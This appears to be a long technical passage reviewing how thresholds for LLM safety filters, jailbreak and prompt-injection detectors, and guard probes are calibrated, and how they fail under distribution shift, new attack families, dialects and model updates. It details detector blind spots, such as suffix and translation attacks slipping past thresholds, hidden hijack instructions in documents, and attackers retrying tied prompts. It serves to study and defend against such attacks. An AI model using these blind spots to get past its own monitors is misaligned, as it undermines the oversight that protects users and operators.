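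The extra generality is useful when a filter checks an answer many times as the model writes it, because false alarms add up over the checks, as they do over the calls in a long agent run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining the loss for a whole answer. The loss is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe answer and 0 otherwise, so the limit applies however many checks there are.

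High-probability control replaces the average loss with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate stays below with probability 1 − δ, and uses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. In tests on step-by-step mathematical answers and on harmful conversations, both this version and the one that controls the average loss kept false alarms within their limits. The average version caught more incorrect mathematical answers, as expected from its looser threshold.

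The quality of the scores mattered too. On a dataset the scoring model was specially trained for, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers. They caught fewer than 80% on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), where Llama Guard supplied the scores. Schirmer and colleagues suggest high-probability control where a single safety violation would do serious harm and there is enough calibration data. That advice suits a limit on missed attacks, which their method can also set, but when the limit is on false alarms, this stricter form of control lets more violations through.

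The choice of confidence bound can matter as much as the choice of guarantee. Hoeffding's bound, in the form that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives, is

U(τ) = R̂(τ) + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

This general-purpose bound works for any loss between 0 and 1 but, like Gowda's bound for MEMSAD, is far too loose when the rate is near zero. To certify a 1% false-positive rate with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 18,400 legitimate prompts with none flagged. The operator would need 862 with the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, and 299 with the exact binomial calculation. A developer who uses a general-purpose bound for a plain false-positive rate therefore gives up some detection for no benefit.

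Kotte compared certification methods on filters that release a language model's answers or extracted data only when a reliability score is high enough. At strict error limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, Bernstein's bound certified 72, and a test based on sequential betting certified 80.

### Testing thresholds one by one

Some rates, such as the share of harmful prompts among those a filter lets through, do not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases. Learn-Then-Test handles these rates by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the rate is above the limit. It accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis.

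Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance of certifying a bad one. Kotte avoids this by testing 200 thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control even though its guarantee is the high-probability kind, so operators can't tell from the name alone which guarantee a method provides.

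Operators can instead choose a threshold on one sample and certify it on another. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that dismisses screening mammograms without a radiologist's review. They chose each threshold on 20% of the cases, applied it once to the other 80%, and calculated an exact 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among the dismissed cases. On a Canadian dataset, their best model dismissed 19.7% of 4,797 cases with a bound of 0.70%, which corresponds to observing one cancer among about 947 dismissals.

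The certificate comes entirely from the second sample. The first contained only 30 cancers, so aiming to catch 98% meant setting the threshold at the lowest score among them, and a threshold set that way misses 3.2% of cancers on average. If the chosen threshold fails certification, an operator may be tempted to try another on the same data, but the stated confidence then no longer holds unless the order of attempts was fixed beforehand.

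For a safety filter, the equivalent of the cancer rate among dismissed cases is the share of attacks among the prompts that get through. A limit on this share guarantees little when attacks are rare. Kotte shows that if a share μ of all inputs is bad and at most a share α of accepted inputs may be bad, a filter must block at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all inputs. When μ is below α, the minimum is zero. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that blocks nothing would satisfy a 0.70% limit.

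Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, combine conformal risk control with the bootstrap. They divide the calibration data into G batches, draw bootstrap samples within each batch, and set the threshold from the average loss over all the samples. On a question-answering dataset, this made the threshold moderately steadier from one run to the next, and a variant with random weights made it steadier still. The guarantee still holds only on average. The method also replaces the usual correction of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, with 1/(G + 1), which makes strict targets harder to meet. With 1,000 prompts in 20 batches, the correction alone is 4.8%, so no threshold could meet a 1% target, which would require at least 99 batches.

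### A test on phishing and spam

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared conformal thresholds with ordinary ones for detecting phishing in public collections of email, a task closely related to prompt filtering. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score the emails, and asked two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that each email was phishing.

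For each scorer, they set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate in four ways. Three used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. Of these, one set the threshold on the raw scores, one after temperature scaling, and one after isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. The fourth used the conformal rule with 2,000 separate legitimate emails. They then tested all the thresholds on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

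| Scorer | Distinct scores | False positives, raw threshold | Detection | False positives, conformal | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw threshold for all three scorers. Isotonic regression also gave the same results for Claude and GPT-4o, but for BERT it produced 1.3% false positives and 99.7% detection. Only the conformal thresholds kept false positives below 1% every time.

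This is weaker evidence for conformal calibration than it looks. With BERT's finely graded scores, the raw threshold did about as well as the conformal one. Claude's 4.0% is too far from the target to be sampling error, since a sample of 1,705 legitimate emails would almost never show a rate of 1% if the true rate were 4%. It is more likely that the rate was high because the filter flagged a large group of emails tied exactly at the threshold. A raw threshold that treated ties as cautiously as the conformal one would probably have avoided most of the excess. Bista and colleagues note that the conformal rule does not improve the ranking, and that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match it exactly.

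The detection rates may also be inflated. Most of the unwanted emails were spam, not phishing. A simple text classifier could also identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time, so the scorers may have learned the quirks of the collections.

### Coarse and saturated scores

Ten distinct scores allow only about ten different thresholds. With GPT-4o's scores, one threshold gave 0.1% false positives and 56.4% detection, and another gave 1.5% false positives and 88.7% detection, but no threshold between them met the 1% target. Bista and colleagues got the same threshold for every target they tried from 0.1% to 1%. With Claude's scores, the threshold was the same for the 1% and 5% targets.

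Rescaling the scores can't add thresholds, because temperature scaling gives emails with the same score the same new score, and isotonic regression can merge groups of emails but never split them. More calibration data shows more precisely which of the few thresholds are acceptable, but it doesn't add any either.

Asking the model several times can produce more distinct scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with randomness switched on and averaged three answers per email, which raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Detection under the conformal rule rose from 28.5% with one random answer to 73.2% with three, and false positives stayed near 0.5%. Averaging three answers took three times as many calls to the model.

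Breaking ties at random also fills the gaps. It raised detection with GPT-4o's original scores to 80.0%, at an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, and two runs with different random numbers gave different decisions on 7.0% of the emails. In a safety filter, an attacker whose prompt fell in a tied group could keep sending it until it got through, unless the operator always used the same random number for the same prompt.

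Reasoning guards like the one Na examined, which gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, are an extreme case of the same problem. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 legitimate calibration prompts had the maximum score. Even an attack with the maximum score then has a p-value of 31/1,001, or 3.1%, so a conformal filter with a 1% target meets its guarantee but is useless because it flags nothing.

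Averaging several runs would probably move few of those scores away from zero or one, because only 2.5% of the guard's verdicts on text changed when Na had it write its reasoning again. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict in a single pass without written reasoning, produces graded scores on which a threshold can be set.

### Limiting missed attacks instead

The same mathematics can limit missed attacks if the calibration set consists of attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. The system updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The calibration set is n malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gave an unsafe answer. The threshold is the least strict one that stops at least γ(n + 1) of these conversations in time. If a new attack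 is exchangeable with them, the system has a probability of at least γ of ending it before the user sees anything unsafe.

The evaluation used six new datasets, four with language models as attackers and two with prompts written by human red-teamers. Each had 168 to 416 calibration conversations. The results showed no violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting. Since the guarantee is a theorem, this mostly confirms that the code and data splits were sound.

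The guarantee is less useful if the system must stop many benign conversations to meet it. To compare systems, Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that 5% of benign conversations ended early. At that setting, the versions of Conf-Guard they had selected on validation data missed between 3.4% and 12.5% of the machine-generated attacks. They missed 19.8% of the human-written attacks against a model with its normal safety behaviour, and 47.2% against one instructed to comply. These last two figures come from only 86 and 89 test attacks, so each could be off by about ten points. Even so, a guarantee to stop 90% of such human-written attacks would require ending far more than 5% of benign conversations.

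Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on as few as 15 conversations and point out that the guarantee holds at any size, which is true on average across calibration sets. A 90% guarantee from 15 conversations requires a threshold that stops all 15, so the threshold depends on the conversation that is hardest to stop. The true miss rate would still be above 10% for 21% of such calibration sets. With 60 conversations, the central 95% range for the miss rate is about 4% to 18%.

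The guarantee also applies per conversation, not per attacker. If a filter misses 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries in ten conversations has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

### What the limit leaves out

A conformal guarantee that limits one type of error does not limit the other. GPT-4o's threshold in the email test met its guarantee on false positives but missed 44% of the unwanted emails. A program that flagged 1% of all prompts at random would also meet that guarantee. Zwart explains that the distribution of the controlled rate depends only on the scores' ranks, whatever the scores look like, but other rates depend on where each group's scores lie. An operator has to measure those other rates on a separate labelled audit set after fixing the threshold.

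A filter can limit both false blocks and misses if it can refer some prompts instead of blocking or answering them. The operator sets an upper threshold from legitimate prompts and a lower one from attacks, and sends anything between them to a human or a stronger classifier. In the normal model, a 1% limit on false blocks puts the upper threshold at 2.33, and a 5% limit on misses puts the lower one at 0.86. About 19% of legitimate prompts and 38% of attacks fall in between. The two limits hold for the first filter's decisions, but the final error rates also depend on how accurately the referred prompts are judged.

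A filter can also meet an overall limit on false positives while blocking a large share of the legitimate prompts in a small group. For example, it can block every biology prompt and still meet a 1% target if biology makes up at most 1% of legitimate prompts. In general, if a group makes up a share q of legitimate prompts, an overall rate of α allows a rate of up to α/q within that group.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in AI agents that send emails or make payments, where hidden text in a document can try to change a detail of the action, such as the recipient. Fields that name a recipient or account made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit could allow violations in about 8% of them. In one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall limit let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields but in every attacked recipient or account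 field.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field. Each kind then needs enough examples, because a group with m calibration examples cannot have an average guarantee below 1/(m + 1). Fields for credentials such as passwords had only 0 to 22 examples, so the lowest limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the language model. Rahman and colleagues pool such groups with other high-risk fields, so these groups lose their separate guarantee.

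The same arithmetic applies when the groups are languages or professions. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1% in every one of 50 groups. For the calculation to hold regardless of how the groups are related, each group can have at most a 0.1% chance of failure. This requires at least 688 legitimate prompts per group, or 34,400 in total, and with that minimum each threshold would be its group's highest score.

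### When is exchangeability believable?

For legitimate traffic on a stable service, exchangeability is a reasonable approximation, because ordinary users ask much the same things from week to week and few of them try to defeat the filter. New attacks don't weaken a limit on false blocks, since that limit is calibrated without attacks. However, an attacker who manages to plant high-scoring prompts in the calibration set will raise the threshold.

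The choice of calibration examples can break the assumption even when traffic is stable. Bista and colleagues note that emails known to be legitimate are not a random sample, because they were cleared automatically, reviewed by analysts or confirmed by customers. In their experiments, BERT's false-positive rate on one collection of legitimate emails was 1.1% when the threshold was set on that collection and 2.1% when it was set on another. For GPT-4o on a different collection, the rates were 0.1% and 1.7%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% throughout.

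If such a mismatch changes no event's probability by more than ε between the calibration population and the new one, the average false-positive rate is at most α + ε. This bound is reassuring at a 10% target but much less so at 1%, where a change affecting 2% of legitimate prompts could triple the rate. Operators also rarely know ε. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases because the models' error rates on the new datasets were above the limit before any filtering.

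The exchangeability assumption fits attackers much less well. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption is weaker than it sounds because it applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them. If a developer hired red teams at random from a pool, each team could change tactics during a conversation without violating it. That argument works for attackers from the same pool, but it does not cover people who arrive after launch, learn from each refusal and share whatever gets through.

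In one experiment that calibrated a threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Real attackers are likely to break it more often, because they look for strategies that the threshold misses.

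## Does a threshold set on test prompts hold on real traffic and new attacks?

Exchangeability can fail even without attacks. Before launch, operators have no live traffic to calibrate on, so most use public test prompts, which differ from what real users write.

Suppose that legitimate test prompts follow the normal model, and that legitimate prompts from real users score half a standard deviation higher on average. A 5% target on the test prompts puts the threshold at 1.64, and 12.6% of real users' prompts score above that. With 200 test prompts, sampling error spreads the realised rate between about 7% and 19%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 11.8% and 13.5%, which is still well above the target because a larger test set reduces sampling error but not the difference between test prompts and real users' prompts.

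The same half-point shift causes a larger relative overshoot when the target is stricter. The actual rate becomes 2.5 times a 5% target, 3.4 times a 1% target and 4.8 times a 0.1% target.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). Four of the detectors use a model's internal values, and a simpler one uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The researchers set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 legitimate prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot.

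| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Chance explains little of this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that with so few calibration prompts, a detector with no mismatch would have a rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. The Beta-binomial law gives nearly the same figure for 200 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts. Sixteen of the 20 rates are above that figure, and most are still too high for chance to explain after correction for multiple comparisons. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

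The small size of the calibration set does not explain the false positives either. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of harmless and harmful examples, and the linear probe is trained on the same bank. Some of the harmless examples come from Dolly. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but the other Dolly prompts still resembled them and scored lower than real users' prompts, so both detectors' thresholds came out too low. Any filter can have this problem if its calibration prompts come from the same source as its training data.

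A threshold that is too low also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over twelve jailbreak families. With a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, it caught 57.0%, and its false-positive rate was 5.4%, close to the target. HiddenDetect's threshold on Mistral, by contrast, was too high for real traffic, and recalibration raised the share of attacks it caught from 3.7% to 9.4%.

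### Attack families on either side of the threshold

The results behind the 57.0% average vary widely. The table gives MTK's detection rate for three of the twelve families after recalibration on ToxicChat, with AUROC in brackets.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Translation attacks | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
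| Template attacks | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| Average of 12 families | 57.0% (0.935) | 74.2% (0.962) | 60.8% (0.943) | 55.4% (0.912) |
| False-positive rate | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

MTK caught only 11.4% of the suffix attacks on Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, even though its AUROC was 0.942, which would usually mean a good detector. In the normal model, that AUROC corresponds to 73% detection at the same false-positive rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold slightly, detection rose to 100% and the false-positive rate rose to 7.6%.

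A jump like this happens when many attacks get nearly the same score. Suppose all the attacks in a family got exactly the same score, and 5.8% of legitimate prompts scored higher. A random attack would then outrank a random legitimate prompt 94.2% of the time, so the AUROC would be 0.942. But any threshold with a false-positive rate below 5.8% would catch none of the attacks, while a threshold just below their shared score would catch all of them. The real scores on Llama-2 were almost this crowded, with 443 of the 500 attacks and 11 of the 500 legitimate prompts falling between the two thresholds.

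The jump falls within the range of 2.4% to 8.4% given earlier for a 5% target and 200 calibration prompts, so ordinary sampling error can determine whether the filter stops this family at all. On Llama-3, where the AUROC was 0.918, the attacks scored further below the threshold, and the filter would miss them with almost any calibration sample.

The released suffix attacks all contain the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores were so close together. The researchers therefore built 850 more, each with a different request. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught more than 93% of the same requests on both models.

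Adding suffix attacks to MTK's bank of harmful examples raised detection of those attacks on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. However, average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, with the threshold reset each time to give 5% false positives. On Mistral, the same change cut average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of suffix attacks.

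In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and chat model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Nobody had adapted these published attacks to the detectors, so an attacker who did would probably evade detection more often.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

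Some legitimate prompts look much more like attacks than others do, and a filter's overall false-positive rate depends on how common they are:

R = Σ q_g R_g

Here q_g is the share of legitimate prompts that belong to group g, and R_g is the false-positive rate within that group. R can change when the mix of prompts changes, even if every R_g stays the same.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured in *PIDS-Bench* how often detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions, flag different kinds of harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, their best detector, a small language model called DeBERTa that they trained for the task, flagged 1.2% of ordinary legitimate prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mention subjects such as security or system prompts, and 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that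 the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. All three figures are averages over five training runs. A second annotator, who could not see the labels or the detectors' verdicts, re-examined 200 of the harmless prompts and agreed with the first on 199.

Shire and Kim warn that these are stress tests, not estimates of what users would experience. The formula gives a rough estimate of the rate users would see. If 1% of legitimate traffic resembled the 872 public prompts and the rest was ordinary, the overall rate would be 1.5%. If the share were 10%, as it might be for a tool used by security staff, the overall rate would be 4.3%.

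Raising the threshold would hardly help, because the detector gave most look-alikes extreme scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored 0.9 or higher and 63% scored 0.1 or lower. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the false-positive rate on these prompts only from about 37% to 32%. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rate on the public look-alikes averaged 22.6%.

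The threshold with the highest F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs, but error rates were stable, and F1 on test data was about 0.99 every time. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error but did not change the false positives at a threshold of 0.5.

Shire and Kim retrained the detector after adding 419 harmless look-alikes, written in the same style as their own 600, to the training data. The false-positive rate on the 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but it barely changed on the public prompts, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on prompts they wrote themselves would have thought the problem was solved.

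### Frozen thresholds and unfamiliar attacks

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how fixed thresholds perform when the attacks change. The study used three released prompt-injection detectors and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to act as a judge. Biswas set the threshold for each to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. The test attacks included direct prompts, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in documents. Biswas divided the hidden instructions into harmful content, such as scams, and hijacks, which change what the model does without any harmful wording.

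| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Hidden harmful content missed | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Hidden hijacks missed | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% | 3% |

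By the Beta law, sampling error with 399 calibration prompts could put the false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%. Most of the rates in the last two rows are far outside that range. About 40% of the hidden attacks succeeded when Biswas ran them against two small language models. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

Changing ProtectAI-v2's threshold would not fix its poor performance on documents. Its AUROC on them was between 0.42 and 0.44, so harmless documents tended to score higher than attacks. Flagging 40% of documents at random would have caught more attacks than the detector did.

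The judge missed 81% of hijacks, partly because its threshold was too high. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a threshold set on documents could have been lower and caught more attacks. Biswas blames the threshold alone, since the judge's scores still separated hijacks from harmless documents with an AUROC of 0.909. But in the normal model, that AUROC gives only 33% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, so the judge would probably still have missed many hijacks with a perfectly placed threshold.

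Biswas mainly claims that when detectors miss attacks, they do so with near-certainty, because the missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less. But the thresholds for the three released detectors were between 0.004 and 0.028, so an attack had to score below 0.028 to count as a miss. The low scores matter if another program treats them as probabilities of harm, but they don't show that these misses were unusually far from the threshold.

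To find out how much detection a perfectly placed threshold would recover, one can choose a new threshold for each test set using its own labels. No operator could do this with live traffic, but it removes the threshold error and leaves only the guard model's weakness. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, reported results of this kind. Their DeBERTa detector, trained on 694 prompts, had the following detection rates at 1% false positives, averaged over three training splits:

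| Test set | Legitimate prompts | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 40 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 34% |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 339 | 35% |
| A larger injection benchmark | 1,993 | 10% |

The 74% is the least reliable figure, because 1% of 40 prompts is less than one prompt. A threshold that flags none of the 40 may still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 7%. The look-alike result also varied between training splits, with a standard deviation of 19 points. But detection on the largest set was only 10% even with the threshold chosen in the detector's favour, so recalibration alone could not have fixed the detector.

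Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner built on the same ProtectAI classifier that Biswas used. On the set with harmless look-alikes, it caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of attacks at a 5% rate. On the larger injection benchmark, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, more than any of the detectors they compared it with. The ranking of detectors also changed with the measure. On the look-alike set, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best F1, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

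Operators may at least be able to detect new kinds of attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal p-values calibrated on attacks instead of legitimate prompts. For each known attack method k, the monitor computes a p-value p_k for how typical an incoming attack is of that method. It averages −log p_k over the last ten attacks and takes the smallest average across the known methods. If this value is high for three steps in a row, meaning that even the best-matching method fits poorly, the monitor raises an alarm and sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review.

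The monitor detected 46% of unseen attack methods, and a version that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%. Adding either to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Qian and colleagues assume a stream of attack prompts from one method at a time. Live traffic mixes attacks with far more legitimate prompts, so an operator would first have to identify the likely attacks, and those the filter misses are the hardest to identify.

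### Languages, dialects and professions

A filter with an overall false-positive rate of 1% can have a much higher rate for a small group, like the biologists in the earlier example. Measurements on guard models suggest that such gaps are common, though their size varies greatly between models.

Subject matter alone can cause false alarms. In Shire and Kim's tests, a detector based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, 1.2% of financial ones and no medical ones. However, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that three small open guard models blocked between 3.8% and 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions while catching at least 97% of harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but caught 46% of the harmful ones. Scientists in filtered fields may have no alternative, since *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency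 for Scientific Progress* (2026) notes that access to unfiltered models remains limited to large corporations.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on the effect of language. The researchers tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and left everything else identical, including the action, so only the language could change the verdict. The largest rise in false positives was 5.0 percentage points, for a mid-sized open model with requests in Amharic. The largest fall in detection was 7.4 points, for a smaller model, also in Amharic.

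Changing the request's language moved the most capable models' average results by about one point at most. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request entirely, so the request's language could hardly have affected them. Individual tasks can change far more than these averages. For one guard, translating a single instruction into Turkish raised the share of blocked steps in that task from 12% to 92%.

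The gap also appears when the text the guard judges is itself in another language. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that three existing guard models caught fewer unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that good results in English do not show that a guard's decision boundary holds in untested languages.

The dialect of an English prompt can affect a filter's results more than a change of language does. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used a language model to rewrite image-generation prompts in five dialects, then ran them through filters at fixed thresholds. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not have the same effect. OpenAI's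 moderation model instead missed slightly more harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English.

A separate threshold for each dialect would fix some of these gaps but not others. In African American English, the open filter flagged about 16 percentage points more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts than in standard English. In the normal model, this means both groups' scores rose together and the distance between them stayed almost the same, at about 1.6 standard deviations. A higher threshold would therefore bring both error rates back to roughly those for standard English. In Chicano English, the distance shrank to 0.9, so a threshold that lowered false positives to 15.6% would catch about 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% in standard English. Using separate thresholds would also require the filter to guess each user's dialect, which people may reasonably object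 to. Kim and colleagues instead removed the gap by retraining the filter on equal amounts of each dialect.

Some measured gaps between groups come from the test rather than the guard model. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines language models that classify hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, and the test had no equivalent sentences for most other groups. Gaps in missed hate speech, however, remained in the same comparison.

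Comparing identical sentences is the fair way to test whether a model treats groups differently. But people who use reclaimed slurs in everyday speech will have more of their harmless messages blocked, and this comparison doesn't count those blocks.

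## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model is updated?

A threshold can also miss its target when the traffic has not changed. If a filter's probe reads a language model's activations, a new version of that model produces different activations for the same prompts. This changes the prompts' scores while the threshold stays fixed.

A guard model that reads only text avoids part of this problem, because a user's prompt gets the same score whichever model answers it. But an updated model writes different answers, which matters if the guard screens answers too. The guard's supplier may also update the guard.

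### Shifted and stretched scores

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·h + b

A prompt's score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. If an update changes the prompt's activations from h to h + d, its score changes by w·d. If w·d is the same for every prompt, all the scores shift by that amount, but if it differs between prompts, the scores can also spread out or bunch together.

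In the normal model used earlier, a 1% target puts the threshold at 2.33. The table gives the error rates at that threshold after an update that shifts or stretches harmful and legitimate scores in the same way. Stretching is measured from the average legitimate score.

| Change to the scores | False-positive rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 57% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 75% |
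| Spread 20% wider | 2.6% | 71% |
| Both of these | 6.4% | 84% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 37% |

The AUROC is 0.96 in every row, because an update that turns each score s into a + k·s, with k positive, keeps the prompts in the same order.

Leaving the threshold at τ after such an update has the same effect as keeping the old scores and moving the threshold to (τ − a)/k. With a shift of 0.5 and a 20% stretch, a threshold of 2.33 is equivalent to 1.52 on the old scores. The update changes the filter's operating point but not its ability to separate attacks from legitimate prompts.

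Even an uneven change may have little effect on AUROC. If scores rose by half a standard deviation for legitimate inputs only, AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.92, but the false-positive rate would more than triple.

### Sixteen public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured these effects on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on one model version's activations for 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version.

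The researchers tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. They counted a threshold as damaged if the false-positive rate on the same legitimate prompts at least doubled or fell by at least half. They averaged each case over five training runs and 1,000 random splits of the legitimate prompts, so an unlucky calibration set does not explain the results.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first phase of the study. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows eight of the 18 cases. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

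| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First phase* | | | | | |
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| *Second phase* | | | | | |
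| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, both instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Tülu 3, second training stage | 0.78 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is 17.4 rather than 15.0 because it is the average of the ratios in the individual splits.) On a service with a million legitimate prompts a day, false blocks would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The rate was higher for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With the probe reading a somewhat later layer of the same model, the share of 250 such prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

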